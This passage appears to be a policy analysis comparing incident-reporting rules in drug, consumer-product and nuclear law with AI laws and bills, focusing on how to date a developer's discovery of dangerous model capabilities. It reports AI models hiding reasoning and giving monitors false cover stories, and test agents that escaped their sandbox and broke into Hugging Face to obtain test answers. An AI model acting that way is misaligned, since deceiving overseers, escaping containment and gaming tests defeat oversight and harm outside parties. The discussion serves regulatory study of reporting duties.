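A report of a dangerous capability would not meet the ICH criteria for a valid report, because it involves no patient. The reporter is usually an employee of the developer, which removes an important check on the date. When a patient phones a drug company, the patient also knows when the call took place. If an AI developer misdates its own test, there may be nobody outside the company to contradict it, unless a group such as Irregular or the UK's AI Security Institute also ran a test.

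Laboratory findings are a closer match to findings about AI capabilities, because they can count even if nobody has been hurt, and the company may have run the study itself. The clinical trial rule covers results from animal or test-tube studies that suggest a significant risk to humans, such as evidence that a drug causes cancer. But the clock starts when the sponsor determines that a result qualifies, not when the result comes in. Under the ICH guideline, companies communicate similar findings about marketed drugs "as soon as possible", with no fixed number of days. Even when a patient in a study of a marketed drug has an adverse event, the US rule requires a 15-day report only if the company concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused it.

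The strictest drug clocks mostly apply to news from outside the company, while companies get more room for judgement about evidence from planned studies. Because a capability evaluation is a planned study, drug law supports a day 0 clock for AI less strongly than the 15-day rule first suggests. There are exceptions, such as the rule in eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports* that gives companies three working days from receipt to report certain information about drugs they have already distributed, even if no patient is involved. Device malfunctions also start a clock without an injury, but a malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, and a model that breaks into a hardened browser may instead be exceeding its intended performance.

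Several parts of the drug and device rules would still work for AI. A low threshold is tolerable if the company can correct its first report later. The invented company could report the automated score, then the rerun, then the experts' view, and say so if the first score turned out to be a false alarm. OpenAI's two browser attacks would fit naturally into a first report and a follow-up. The rule that a report is no admission of cause would also translate easily: a developer could report a worrying score without conceding that the model had crossed a threshold. (That wouldn't necessarily keep the report out of a lawsuit.)

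The device rule is also useful because it requires records of events that the company decides not to report. Manufacturers must document how they decided whether an event was reportable. If a qualified person, such as a physician or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device wasn't responsible, the company needn't report the event, but it must keep the information behind that conclusion. The manufacturer must keep these files for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and the FDA may inspect and copy them. Anthropic's early claims that Claude Mythos Preview had made major research contributions would belong in such a file, with the date of each claim and the reasons for rejecting it.

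A reporting rule for AI would need its own minimum facts in place of the patient and the outside reporter. A workable set might be an exact model version, a described test, a result above a preset threshold, and a named person who read the result. "Unexpected" could mean more dangerous than anything the developer had already reported about that model, so that the developer wouldn't have to file a new report after every test run.

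An AI developer has more control over its discovery date than a drug company has over day zero. Patients and doctors contact a drug company without being asked, but a developer that doesn't run a test has no result to report. The device rules partly address this problem. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a company reporting an event to include whatever it could learn by testing the device. But that duty begins only after somebody has noticed an event. A receipt-based clock for capabilities would need a separate duty to test at set times, such as before internal deployment.

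## Whose knowledge counts as the company's: consumer product and nuclear rules

Under US consumer product law, a company that sells heaters or cribs has to report dangers it knew about and dangers it would have known about if it had been careful. The law treats a company as having knowledge that an employee had or that reasonable care would have revealed, which is called imputed knowledge. For suppliers of nuclear equipment, by contrast, the time limit starts only when somebody finishes writing the problem down.

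### What an employee knew and what care would have revealed

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report "immediately" to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

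Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a company has information once an official or employee receives it who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. That person needn't be a manager. An engineer who understands that a plastic casing shouldn't burn would count, but a receptionist who passes on the engineer's letter probably wouldn't.

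The CPSC also treats the company as knowing whatever a reasonable person in its position would know. That includes what it would have learned by taking due care to check whether complaints were true, even if it never read the complaints.

Another part of the same rules sets the time limits, which exclude weekends and holidays (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005 edition). Information should normally get from the employee to the chief executive, or whoever is responsible for reporting, within five days. If it isn't clear that the company has to report, it may investigate, normally for up to 10 days. After that, the CPSC assumes that the company has considered everything a diligent investigation would have found, even if it never investigated. The company must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports a conclusion of danger, even if it is still investigating. The law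 firm Arnold & Porter's analysis *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) gives the 10-day and 24-hour periods as current and adds that a company can investigate for longer if it can show that the extra time is reasonable.

On the most generous reading, the three periods run consecutively and total 16 working days. Many companies will have less time, because the first piece of information can be enough on its own and the CPSC tells them not to wait for "complete or accurate risk estimates". Quality control and engineering data can start the first period, as can complaints and injuries, so the rule fits capability evaluations better than most of the drug rules do.

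For an AI developer, the duty of care would matter most after a first worrying score. Suppose the invented company's model passes the alert level on day 0 and nobody reruns the test. Once the time for an investigation had run out, a regulator with a rule like the CPSC's could treat the company as knowing what a competent rerun would have shown. Proving what it would have shown would be harder, because the result depends on elicitation and the regulator would need the same version of the model, which the company may no longer have.

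The CPSC's rule would be harder to apply to a developer that had never tested whether its models could hack. The rule mostly concerns following up complaints and other claims that have already reached the company. Its broader wording about what a reasonable person would know might cover a company that never ran tests, but a court would first have to decide which tests a reasonable developer runs.

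### Discovery as a finished document

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rule called *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, known as Part 21 in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers companies that build or run nuclear facilities and companies that supply them with safety-related parts and services. Part 21 defines discovery as "the completion of the documentation first identifying the existence of a deviation", if the deviation might be associated with a substantial safety hazard. A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements the parties agreed on, such as a pipe with thinner walls than the contract specifies. The same definition of discovery applies to failures to comply with NRC requirements.

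After discovery, the company has up to 60 days to evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. If it can't finish in time, it must send the NRC an interim report by that deadline, describing the problem and stating when the evaluation will be complete. If the evaluation finds a defect, the company has five working days to inform a director or "responsible officer", meaning a president, vice-president or other person with executive authority over the work. The officer then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. That report must give the date on which the company obtained the information about the defect, which can be earlier than the discovery date because people usually learn of a problem before they finish writing it up.

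The definition is easy to check. A finished document normally has a date, so an inspector doesn't have to work out what an engineer understood at a given time. But an engineer who mentions a problem only in conversation may not trigger any deadline, and a manager who leaves a memo in draft may delay one, so the definition, read alone, rewards companies for writing less down.

Part 21 limits this problem by requiring companies to adopt procedures for evaluating deviations as soon as practicable, keep each evaluation for at least five years, even if it found no hazard, and let the NRC inspect their records. An inspector who finds a measurement outside the specification can ask for the matching evaluation. If none exists, the company may have broken the rule even though the 60 days never started. License holders who violate these requirements can face civil penalties, and willful violations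 can be crimes.

Officers of some companies, such as suppliers without an NRC license, face a civil penalty only if they "knowingly and consciously" fail to notify the NRC, which gives them an incentive to avoid being told about defects. The five-day limit for informing an officer makes this harder. An officer who obtains information reasonably indicating a defect must notify the NRC even if no one has completed the paperwork.

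When engineers notice a problem but neither write it down nor tell their superiors, the NRC can learn of it only if someone contacts the agency. The NRC accepts collect calls from individuals, and Part 21 provides for withholding the identity of some people who report defects.

Such a system might work better for AI than for pipes, because automated evaluations produce logs without anyone choosing to write them. An inspector could list every score above an alert level and ask to see the follow-up evaluation. Undocumented findings would still be a problem when an expert tries things out on a model, as OpenAI's specialists partly did when they directed Astra at a browser.

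### Both rules applied to the 35 days

Taken literally, neither rule would help much before release. The CPSC's reporting duty covers products that companies have already distributed, and most of Part 21's definition of a defect covers components that a supplier has delivered or offered to a customer. A legislature that borrowed either rule would have to treat internal use of a model as a kind of delivery. The table is based on the assumptions that it has done so, that a tester reads the first score on day 0, and that the testers finish writing up the problem on day 4, after the rerun.

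| Rule | Assumption | Clock starts | Report or first notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | The first score is enough | Day 0 | Day 1 |
| Consumer product | The rerun is enough | Day 4 | Day 7 |
| Consumer product | It takes the experts' confirmation | Day 11 | Day 14 |
| Consumer product | The evidence stays unclear and the company uses every period | Day 0 | Day 22 |
| Nuclear | The committee completes the evaluation on day 20 | Day 4 | Day 27 |
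| Nuclear | The evaluation takes all 60 days | Day 4 | Day 73 |
| Nuclear | Nobody writes the problem up or tells an officer | Never | Never |

Under the consumer product rule, the regulator hears at least 13 days before the release on day 35, even in the slowest case. The committee's decision on day 20 doesn't affect the deadline, because by then the company already has information that reasonably supports a conclusion of danger.

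Under the nuclear rule, the committee's speed matters more than the discovery date. If the committee finishes on day 20, the notice is due by day 27 whether the testers wrote up the problem on day 0 or day 11. If a responsible officer sits on the committee, the notice is due by day 22. The discovery date only sets the deadline for the evaluation, and the 60 days allowed are too long for this company. If the evaluation took all 60 days, the notice could arrive 38 days after the model's public release, and an interim report on day 64 would also come after the release. For Claude Mythos Preview, fewer than 60 days passed between the start of internal use and the system card.

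### The Gree dehumidifiers

Charley Loh and Simon Chu were the first executives sentenced to prison for failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act. Loh was chief executive of Gree USA, Chu was its chief administrative officer, and both owned part of the company. Gree USA imported and sold dehumidifiers that caught fire, which Gree Electric Appliances of Zhuhai made in China.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) indictment, Chu and Loh were first warned on about July 26, 2012, when they saw a customer's video of a burning dehumidifier like theirs. *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (Retail & Consumer Products Law, 2025) reports that Chu had the plastic tested for flammability in August, and it burned. Engineers and officers at both companies investigated that month, but nobody told the CPSC. On September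 4, Loh emailed a manager at Gree's Hong Kong affiliate about the dehumidifiers and Gree USA's testing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's (2021) agreement with the manufacturer.

On September 19, Loh and Chu met representatives of the manufacturer. Prosecutors gave the fullest account of what followed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). At the meeting, the two men confirmed the defects and agreed with others to "handle it cold" for six to nine months. Gree executives expected cooler autumn and winter weather to prevent most fires, according to a court filing quoted by Courthouse News.

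The prosecutors described the losses of ten households, seven of which had fires between September 23 and December 17, 2012. The first of those seven fires was four days after the meeting. One buyer got a dehumidifier on October 28, more than five weeks after the executives had confirmed the defects, and it caught fire on December 12. During these months, an outside laboratory also confirmed the hazard, and the executives' own lawyer warned them that they had to report it.

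They first reported to the CPSC in March 2013, without mentioning the defects. Their fuller report in April described the machines as "safe for use as intended". The recall of about 2.2 million dehumidifiers came on September 12, 2013, almost 14 months after the video.

The penalties took much longer. The Gree companies agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016 and a criminal resolution worth $91 million in 2021. On November 16, 2023, a jury convicted Loh and Chu of conspiracy to defraud the United States and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud. On June 16, 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Prosecutors had asked for ten years each, and the defendants for probation. Cooley's *Compliance Lessons From 1st-Ever Product Safety Sentences* (2025) reports that both men appealed their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit.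 A reversal would weaken the case as a precedent for prosecuting individuals, but it wouldn't undo the companies' admission, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gree Appliance Companies Charged*, that senior executives learned of the defects in September 2012.

The authorities used two different starting dates. The CPSC's civil case went back to July 2012, when Gree first learned of incidents. Loh had seen the video himself, so the company didn't need five days for the news to reach him. It had 10 working days to investigate and one to report, which made its report due by August 10. The criminal case against the executives relied mainly on what they knew by September, probably because the crime requires a "knowing and willful" failure to report. By then the executives had test results and several reports of defects, and had met to discuss what to do. A regulator that wants early warnings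 can use the date of the first signal, even though a prosecutor would need a date by which hardly any doubt remained.

Prosecutors used recorded meetings, emails, company presentations and sworn testimony to prove what the executives knew. Nobody had created this evidence to establish a discovery date. If the executives had spoken only by phone, investigators would still have had the video and the plastic test, but much less evidence of how the two men interpreted them.

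The CPSC could not rely on a company's own statement of the date. It alleged that Gree had knowingly given the wrong date for when it learned that the machines failed a flammability standard, according to the trade publication Product Safety Letter. A company can also misstate how much it knew. The air conditioner importer Royal Sovereign admitted telling the CPSC that it knew of two fires when it knew of at least 16, and received an $8 million criminal fine in April 2026 (Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026)). An AI developer could likewise give the correct date of one worrying test and leave out the others, which is a reason for a discovery record to list every relevant test.

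### Evaluators, contractors, committees and AI agents

Loh and Chu saw the evidence themselves, but in an AI company the people who first see it may work several levels below the board. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen unnamed people, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false "cover story".

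Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. That complaint is about the executives' judgement and doesn't establish which test results they had seen. Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed such risks in public. In response to the article, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. But executives can be aware of the risks in general while a particular result stays with the team that found it.

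Under the consumer product rule, the company would know of a false cover story as soon as a researcher who understood its significance saw it, while under the nuclear definition it would discover the problem only when someone finished writing it up. Under either rule, a fear that a model is too dangerous to release is hard to date unless somebody connects it to an observation. A discovery record would need to include the test or incident behind the fear and the name of the person who saw it.

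The employee who evaluates the model has the best claim to be the person whose knowledge counts, at least for a reporting deadline. (Securities fraud cases also require intent or recklessness.) But an evaluator can't tell whether a score matters without knowing what would count as dangerous. Someone who saw only the lower of Astra's two biology scores, or didn't know the alert level, might reasonably have seen no cause for concern. A company could exploit this by giving the scores to one team and the alert levels to another. The duty of care would partly address this, since a reasonable company would compare the two, but printing the alert level next to every score would be simpler.

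If only the safety committee's knowledge counted as the company's, a developer could postpone its discovery date by postponing a meeting. A developer would probably object that testers see strange results all the time and that only the committee can judge them. The objection has some merit, as Anthropic's early false alarms about Claude Mythos Preview's research contributions show. But the consumer product rule lets a company investigate unclear information after an employee receives it, which gives the committee time to think without letting the company claim that it knew nothing until the committee met.

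It is less clear whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the company's. The CPSC's rule refers to an "official or employee", which may leave out an outside laboratory, whereas the drug guideline expressly includes contractors. Part 21 makes many contractors responsible in their own right, because its definition of a component includes safety-related testing and consulting services. A supplier that discovers a deviation but concludes that it can't judge whether the deviation is dangerous must tell its customers within five working days of that conclusion. A similar rule would suit a company like Irregular, which can measure how well a model hacks but may not know what safeguards the developer plans. The laboratory would date its finding and pass it on, and the developer's time limit would start when it received the finding, at the latest. If a government institute tests a model independently,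 the developer shouldn't be treated as knowing the result until the institute shares it.

An AI agent that runs tests and reads the results doesn't fit the CPSC's wording because it is neither an official nor an employee. If the agent finds a dangerous capability and nobody opens its report for three weeks, the company would be treated as knowing only under the duty of care, on the argument that a careful company reads its own test reports. The nuclear definition could produce an earlier date because it requires completed documentation but doesn't specify who must write it, so an agent's report might count as soon as it is finished. But the documentation must fall within the company's evaluation procedures, and the company could write those so that an agent's report is only a draft until a person signs it.

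Treating every line an agent writes as the company's knowledge would be excessive, because agents can produce more text than anyone could read and some of it will be wrong. A workable rule could require agents to send any result above the alert level to a named employee, and give that employee a fixed time to read it. The five working days the CPSC allows for news to reach the chief executive would be one starting point, though a shorter limit seems reasonable because an alert can cross a company in seconds. When the time ran out, the company would count as knowing the result whether or not the employee had opened the message. This wouldn't help if the agent missed or misreported the capability. To catch that, people would have to check some of the raw test results themselves, and the discovery record would have to show which ones they had checked and when.

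## What AI laws and bills require developers to date and report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to a government within days of learning of them. Discovering that a model could cause an incident doesn't start the time limit, and none of these laws requires developers to keep an ongoing log of such discoveries. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would start a time limit when a developer discovers that a model could cause an incident and require the developer to state the date of that discovery, but it wouldn't require a log either.

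### The rules side by side

California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that some of its heavier duties, including a yearly audit, begin only in 2028.

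Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Enforcement was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

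| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Contents of the report | Records to keep | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovering it; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date of the incident, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Information redacted from published documents, 5 years | $1 million per violation |
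| New York (from 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Date of the incident, why it qualifies, short description | Redacted information, 5 years; audit reports, while the model is deployed plus 5 years | Same as New York |
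| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Timeline, chain of events, harm, the model's role, root cause, corrective action | Incident records, at least 5 years; risk management records, at least 10 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Moran bill | Listed capabilities, behaviour, thefts and near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Description, date or approximate period of discovery, known causes, security implications | No period set | $2 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

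All frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the states' fines for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold.

### Incidents that count and capabilities that don't

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act, lists four kinds. Two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, which count only if they lead to death or injury. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

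California's legislature states in the findings at the start of its act that reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and the New York State Legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. But neither legislature required developers to report an emerging capability.

The invented company would therefore not have to report anything from its 35 days to a state. If a thief copied the model on day 9, the company would have to report the theft to a state only if it led to death or injury. If a criminal used the released model to attack a hospital on day 50 and three patients died, the state laws would probably still not apply, because three deaths are far short of 50 and a person directed the attack. Under the EU code, the company would have five days to report the theft. It would have ten days to report the deaths, or two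 if the attack seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

State officials would also find it hard to tell whether a report was on time, because the forms ask for the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it. Suppose an incident happens on June 1 and California receives the report on July 1. The report is on time if the developer discovered the incident on June 16 and about two weeks late if it discovered it on June 2, but the form would be the same in both cases. Drug companies have to give the date they received the news, which is how the FDA could show that Novo Nordisk's report was late.

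The states differ on when the reporting period begins. California counts from "discovering" the incident, without defining discovery or specifying whose knowledge counts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, or 72 hours from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If a developer could pick the later of the two, the second would be pointless, so the period presumably runs from whichever comes first. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has the power to make rules and could settle the point. The Illinois General Assembly left out the determination, so the period there runs only from when the developer learns such facts.

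The Illinois wording would also work for dangerous capabilities. If a legislature extended it to them, the invented company's 72 hours would probably start when the outside experts confirmed the result on day 11. The report would be due on day 14, three weeks before the release.

### What developers have to write down

Under state law, a large developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model, summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The only date this report must contain is the model's release date. The developer must keep any information it redacts from the report, but this duty doesn't cover information it never included.

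Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, though a developer can propose a different schedule. This is the closest state law comes to requiring a report on an unreleased model's capabilities, but the summary may come late. If the invented company sent its last summary the day before the first high score, the next would be due around day 90, almost eight weeks after the release. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That would provide the information sooner, but the timing would still depend on when internal use began rather than when the company discovered the capability.

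A developer could become legally required to keep a discovery record by promising to keep one. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they define and assess capability thresholds, and Kodama and Chen note that the commitments in it are legally binding. A company that promised to log every result above its alert level could be fined for failing to do so, which gives companies a reason to leave that promise out.

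The three states also forbid companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. To test that defence, an attorney general would need to know what the company's testers had seen by the day of the statement, but the laws don't require anyone to record when testers discovered a dangerous capability.

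From 2028, Illinois's audits may expose some of these dates. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include dated test results, although the company may forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes. The act limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, which is narrower than Levi and colleagues' description of it as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The 72-hour rule is in a different section, so an auditor might never check whether the company reported its incidents on time.

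The EU code contains the best official argument for keeping discovery records. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces that part of the code, states near the start that companies can't wait until a serious incident happens to begin documenting it, because by the time they learn of it, information about what could have led to it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Signatories therefore accept that they need to track relevant information beforehand. They also agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a rule also found in drug law.

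The code partly creates a duty to test at set times, which drug law lacks. Signatories commit to running lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, defined by factors such as time, training computing power, or who has access. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests testing each time effective computing power doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving new teams access. Signatories also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market and, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. An official who knows the trigger points can work out when a test result should have existed, even if the company never mentions it.

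Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This would make it harder for a company to make up its starting belief afterwards. For example, if the invented company had predicted in January that it would have a dangerous hacking model by summer, it could hardly claim in June that it had assumed the first high score was a fluke.

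Signatories keep detailed records of their safety and risk management work for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Those records would probably contain many dated test results, from which an investigator could reconstruct a discovery. But a company can document its evaluations and decisions without ever fixing the day on which it learned of a capability. (The code does require a version number and date for every change to a company's framework.)

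Incident reports under the code are also more useful than those under state law. They must include a timeline, the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). After the hospital attack, a thorough analysis would have to consider whether earlier tests had shown the hacking ability, so a regulator might well learn the discovery date, though only after patients had died. The company would send updates every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

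Article 52 of the EU AI Act sets a deadline that depends on a model's capabilities and applies before any incident. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criterion for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. In practice, the notification date therefore depends on the training schedule, and a developer can meet the deadline before running any tests for hacking or weapons capabilities.

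### Moran's seven-day clock

Moran's U.S. House bill would require developers to report some dangerous capabilities even if nobody has used them. These are capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, if they could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Developers would also have to report stolen weights, attempts by a model to evade human control, and near misses that would have been worse without luck or an outsider's intervention. The Secretary of Commerce could add to the list.

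Only some evaluation results would count. A model's attempt to deceive its testers is exempt if it occurred only in a test designed to provoke it, the model wasn't in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. The clauses on hacking and weapons have no such exemption, so the invented company's test scores could trigger a report. The clause on models that speed up AI research applies only if the model has shown the ability "when unprompted", which could exclude most evaluations because testers normally give the model a task.

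A developer would have seven days from the date it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. This wording fits an incident better than a capability, which doesn't occur on a particular day. The most sensible reading is that the seven days start when the developer knows or reasonably believes that its model has the capability. For the invented company, the start date depends on which event led it to believe this.

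| Event that starts the clock | Report due | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, automated test | Day 7 | 28 days |
| Day 4, rerun | Day 11 | 24 days |
| Day 11, outside experts | Day 18 | 17 days |
| Day 20, committee's decision | Day 27 | 8 days |

Even on the reading most favourable to the company, the government hears eight days before the release, rather than on release day as it would under a 15-day limit. A shorter deadline therefore makes the dispute over the starting date less important, but doesn't eliminate it.

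Day 11 seems the most likely answer, because that was when testers who had earlier put the chance that the model had the ability at 5% first thought it more likely than not. A regulator could argue for day 4, because the bill covers capabilities that "could" help attackers, and a repeated high score may be enough to show that. The company could reply that the bill depends on what the company believed, and that it had formed no belief until its committee met. New York and Illinois rule out that reply by starting the clock when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief, even if it hasn't drawn the conclusion. Adopting their wording would strengthen Moran's bill.

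The answer could greatly affect the penalty. The maximum is $2 million for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence. If the company reported on day 27 and the Secretary of Commerce decided that the report was due on day 7, the report would be 20 days late and the company could owe up to $40 million. The Secretary would have to consider the company's good faith, so the actual penalty might be much lower. California's maximum for a single late incident report is $1 million.

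The report would also have to give the date or approximate period when the developer "discovered the relevant information". This may be earlier than the date that starts the clock. A company that formed its belief on day 11 had relevant information on day 0, and an honest report would mention both. The Secretary could then see that confirmation took 11 days and ask why. A less forthcoming company could use the words "approximate period" to justify writing "early June". Requiring the dates of the first result, the confirmation and the decision would prevent this, with almost no extra work for a company that keeps a discovery record.

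Under the bill, developers could report before they have every fact. It provides for supplementary reports as more information arrives, and directs the Secretary to design the rules for cases where the facts are still incomplete. Developers therefore couldn't use missing facts as an excuse to wait until the committee has met. The bill also restricts how governments and courts may use a report against the company that filed it.

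The bill's weakest point is that it sets no period for which developers must keep their test results. The Secretary could demand a developer's documents, inspect them and take testimony under oath, which would help check a reported date. But a company could delete its logs every month and have little to hand over. Representative Lieu's bill on forensic records wouldn't fill this gap, because it applies only after certain incidents.

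The duty also wouldn't begin until the Secretary had decided which models and developers it covers, for which the bill allows 180 days. Reporting under the federal law might not satisfy the states either. California, New York and Illinois each let developers comply by following a federal incident-reporting rule, but only one that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. The bill's seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, which Moran's bill does not include.

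### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how these rules apply in practice. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident during OpenAI's tests of the hacking skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had cut the agents off from the internet. The agents got out of the test environment, went online and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without being instructed to.

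Both of those are announcement dates. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered several questions unanswered, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and then to contain it, and how quickly it alerted those affected. They also asked whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before that should have warned it, which a discovery record could show.

Without those dates, nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have met a deadline. If it discovered the incident before July 6, a 15-day limit would have expired before its announcement. If it first learned of its agents' role from Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16, it would have met a 15-day limit easily, but a 72-hour limit would have run out on July 19. (OpenAI may also have told officials privately before it told the public.)

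The question may not matter in practice, because Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or enormous damage, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth, deception of the developer, has three conditions, the first of which is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents did get around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have just been using every available means to finish the task, and it wasn't clear whether they had tried to hide their actions.

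Arnold and Llerena think the second condition, that the behaviour occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, is arguably met. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking in a closed environment and presumably didn't expect an attack on a real company. They consider the third condition, that the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with little financial harm falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

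The third condition seems more open to argument than that. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI's agents had just carried one out. An attorney general could argue that the attack was strong evidence of greater risk, however much damage it did. But the first condition would still be in doubt, and a developer's lawyers need to show only that one condition wasn't met. Arnold and Llerena also object that officials can't judge whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until they have the details, which a report is supposed to supply.

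Moran's bill would probably have covered the break-in. The agents circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorized access to another company's systems, and the exemption for tests probably wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI's test wasn't designed to make them escape. If earlier tests had shown OpenAI that the unreleased model could attack important systems, the bill's clause on hacking capabilities would have started the seven-day deadline then, possibly before the break-in. The EU code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but enforcement of the code hadn't begun.

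Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting requirements should focus on the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including unexpected findings, signs of advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures. They also want laws to focus more on models that aren't yet public, since developers will often be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. Both changes would extend the law to capabilities that developers discover in their models.

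They are less worried about speed, arguing that only the most severe incidents need a rapid response and that periodic reports would suit many others, including events like the Hugging Face breach. Periodic reporting would spare companies from writing long reports during an emergency, but it would make the dates in each report more important. If a regulator hears about a capability two months after a company found it, the regulator needs a dated account to tell whether the company acted in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be a one-line notice at the time and a full report later, which is close to what Arnold and Llerena propose for cases where fast reporting would be disruptive.

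They also complain that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about companies' internal use of models. Illinois's act expressly lets officials send incident reports to the federal government, but it gives no such permission for the summaries of internal-use risks. An early warning about an unreleased model could therefore reach a state agency but not a federal agency better placed to act on it. New York's act allows its office to pass on both the reports and the summaries.

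### Other proposals in Congress

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The July text gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which included unauthorized access to model weights, deception of the developer and loss of control of a model, even if no harm resulted. The escape of OpenAI's agents would probably have counted as a loss of control. A report had to contain little more than the date of the incident, the reason it qualified and whether it involved internal use. Like the state laws, the bill did not require developers to report the date they discovered the incident. It also gave officials no power to demand documents, and it would have displaced the incident-reporting rules in all three state laws.

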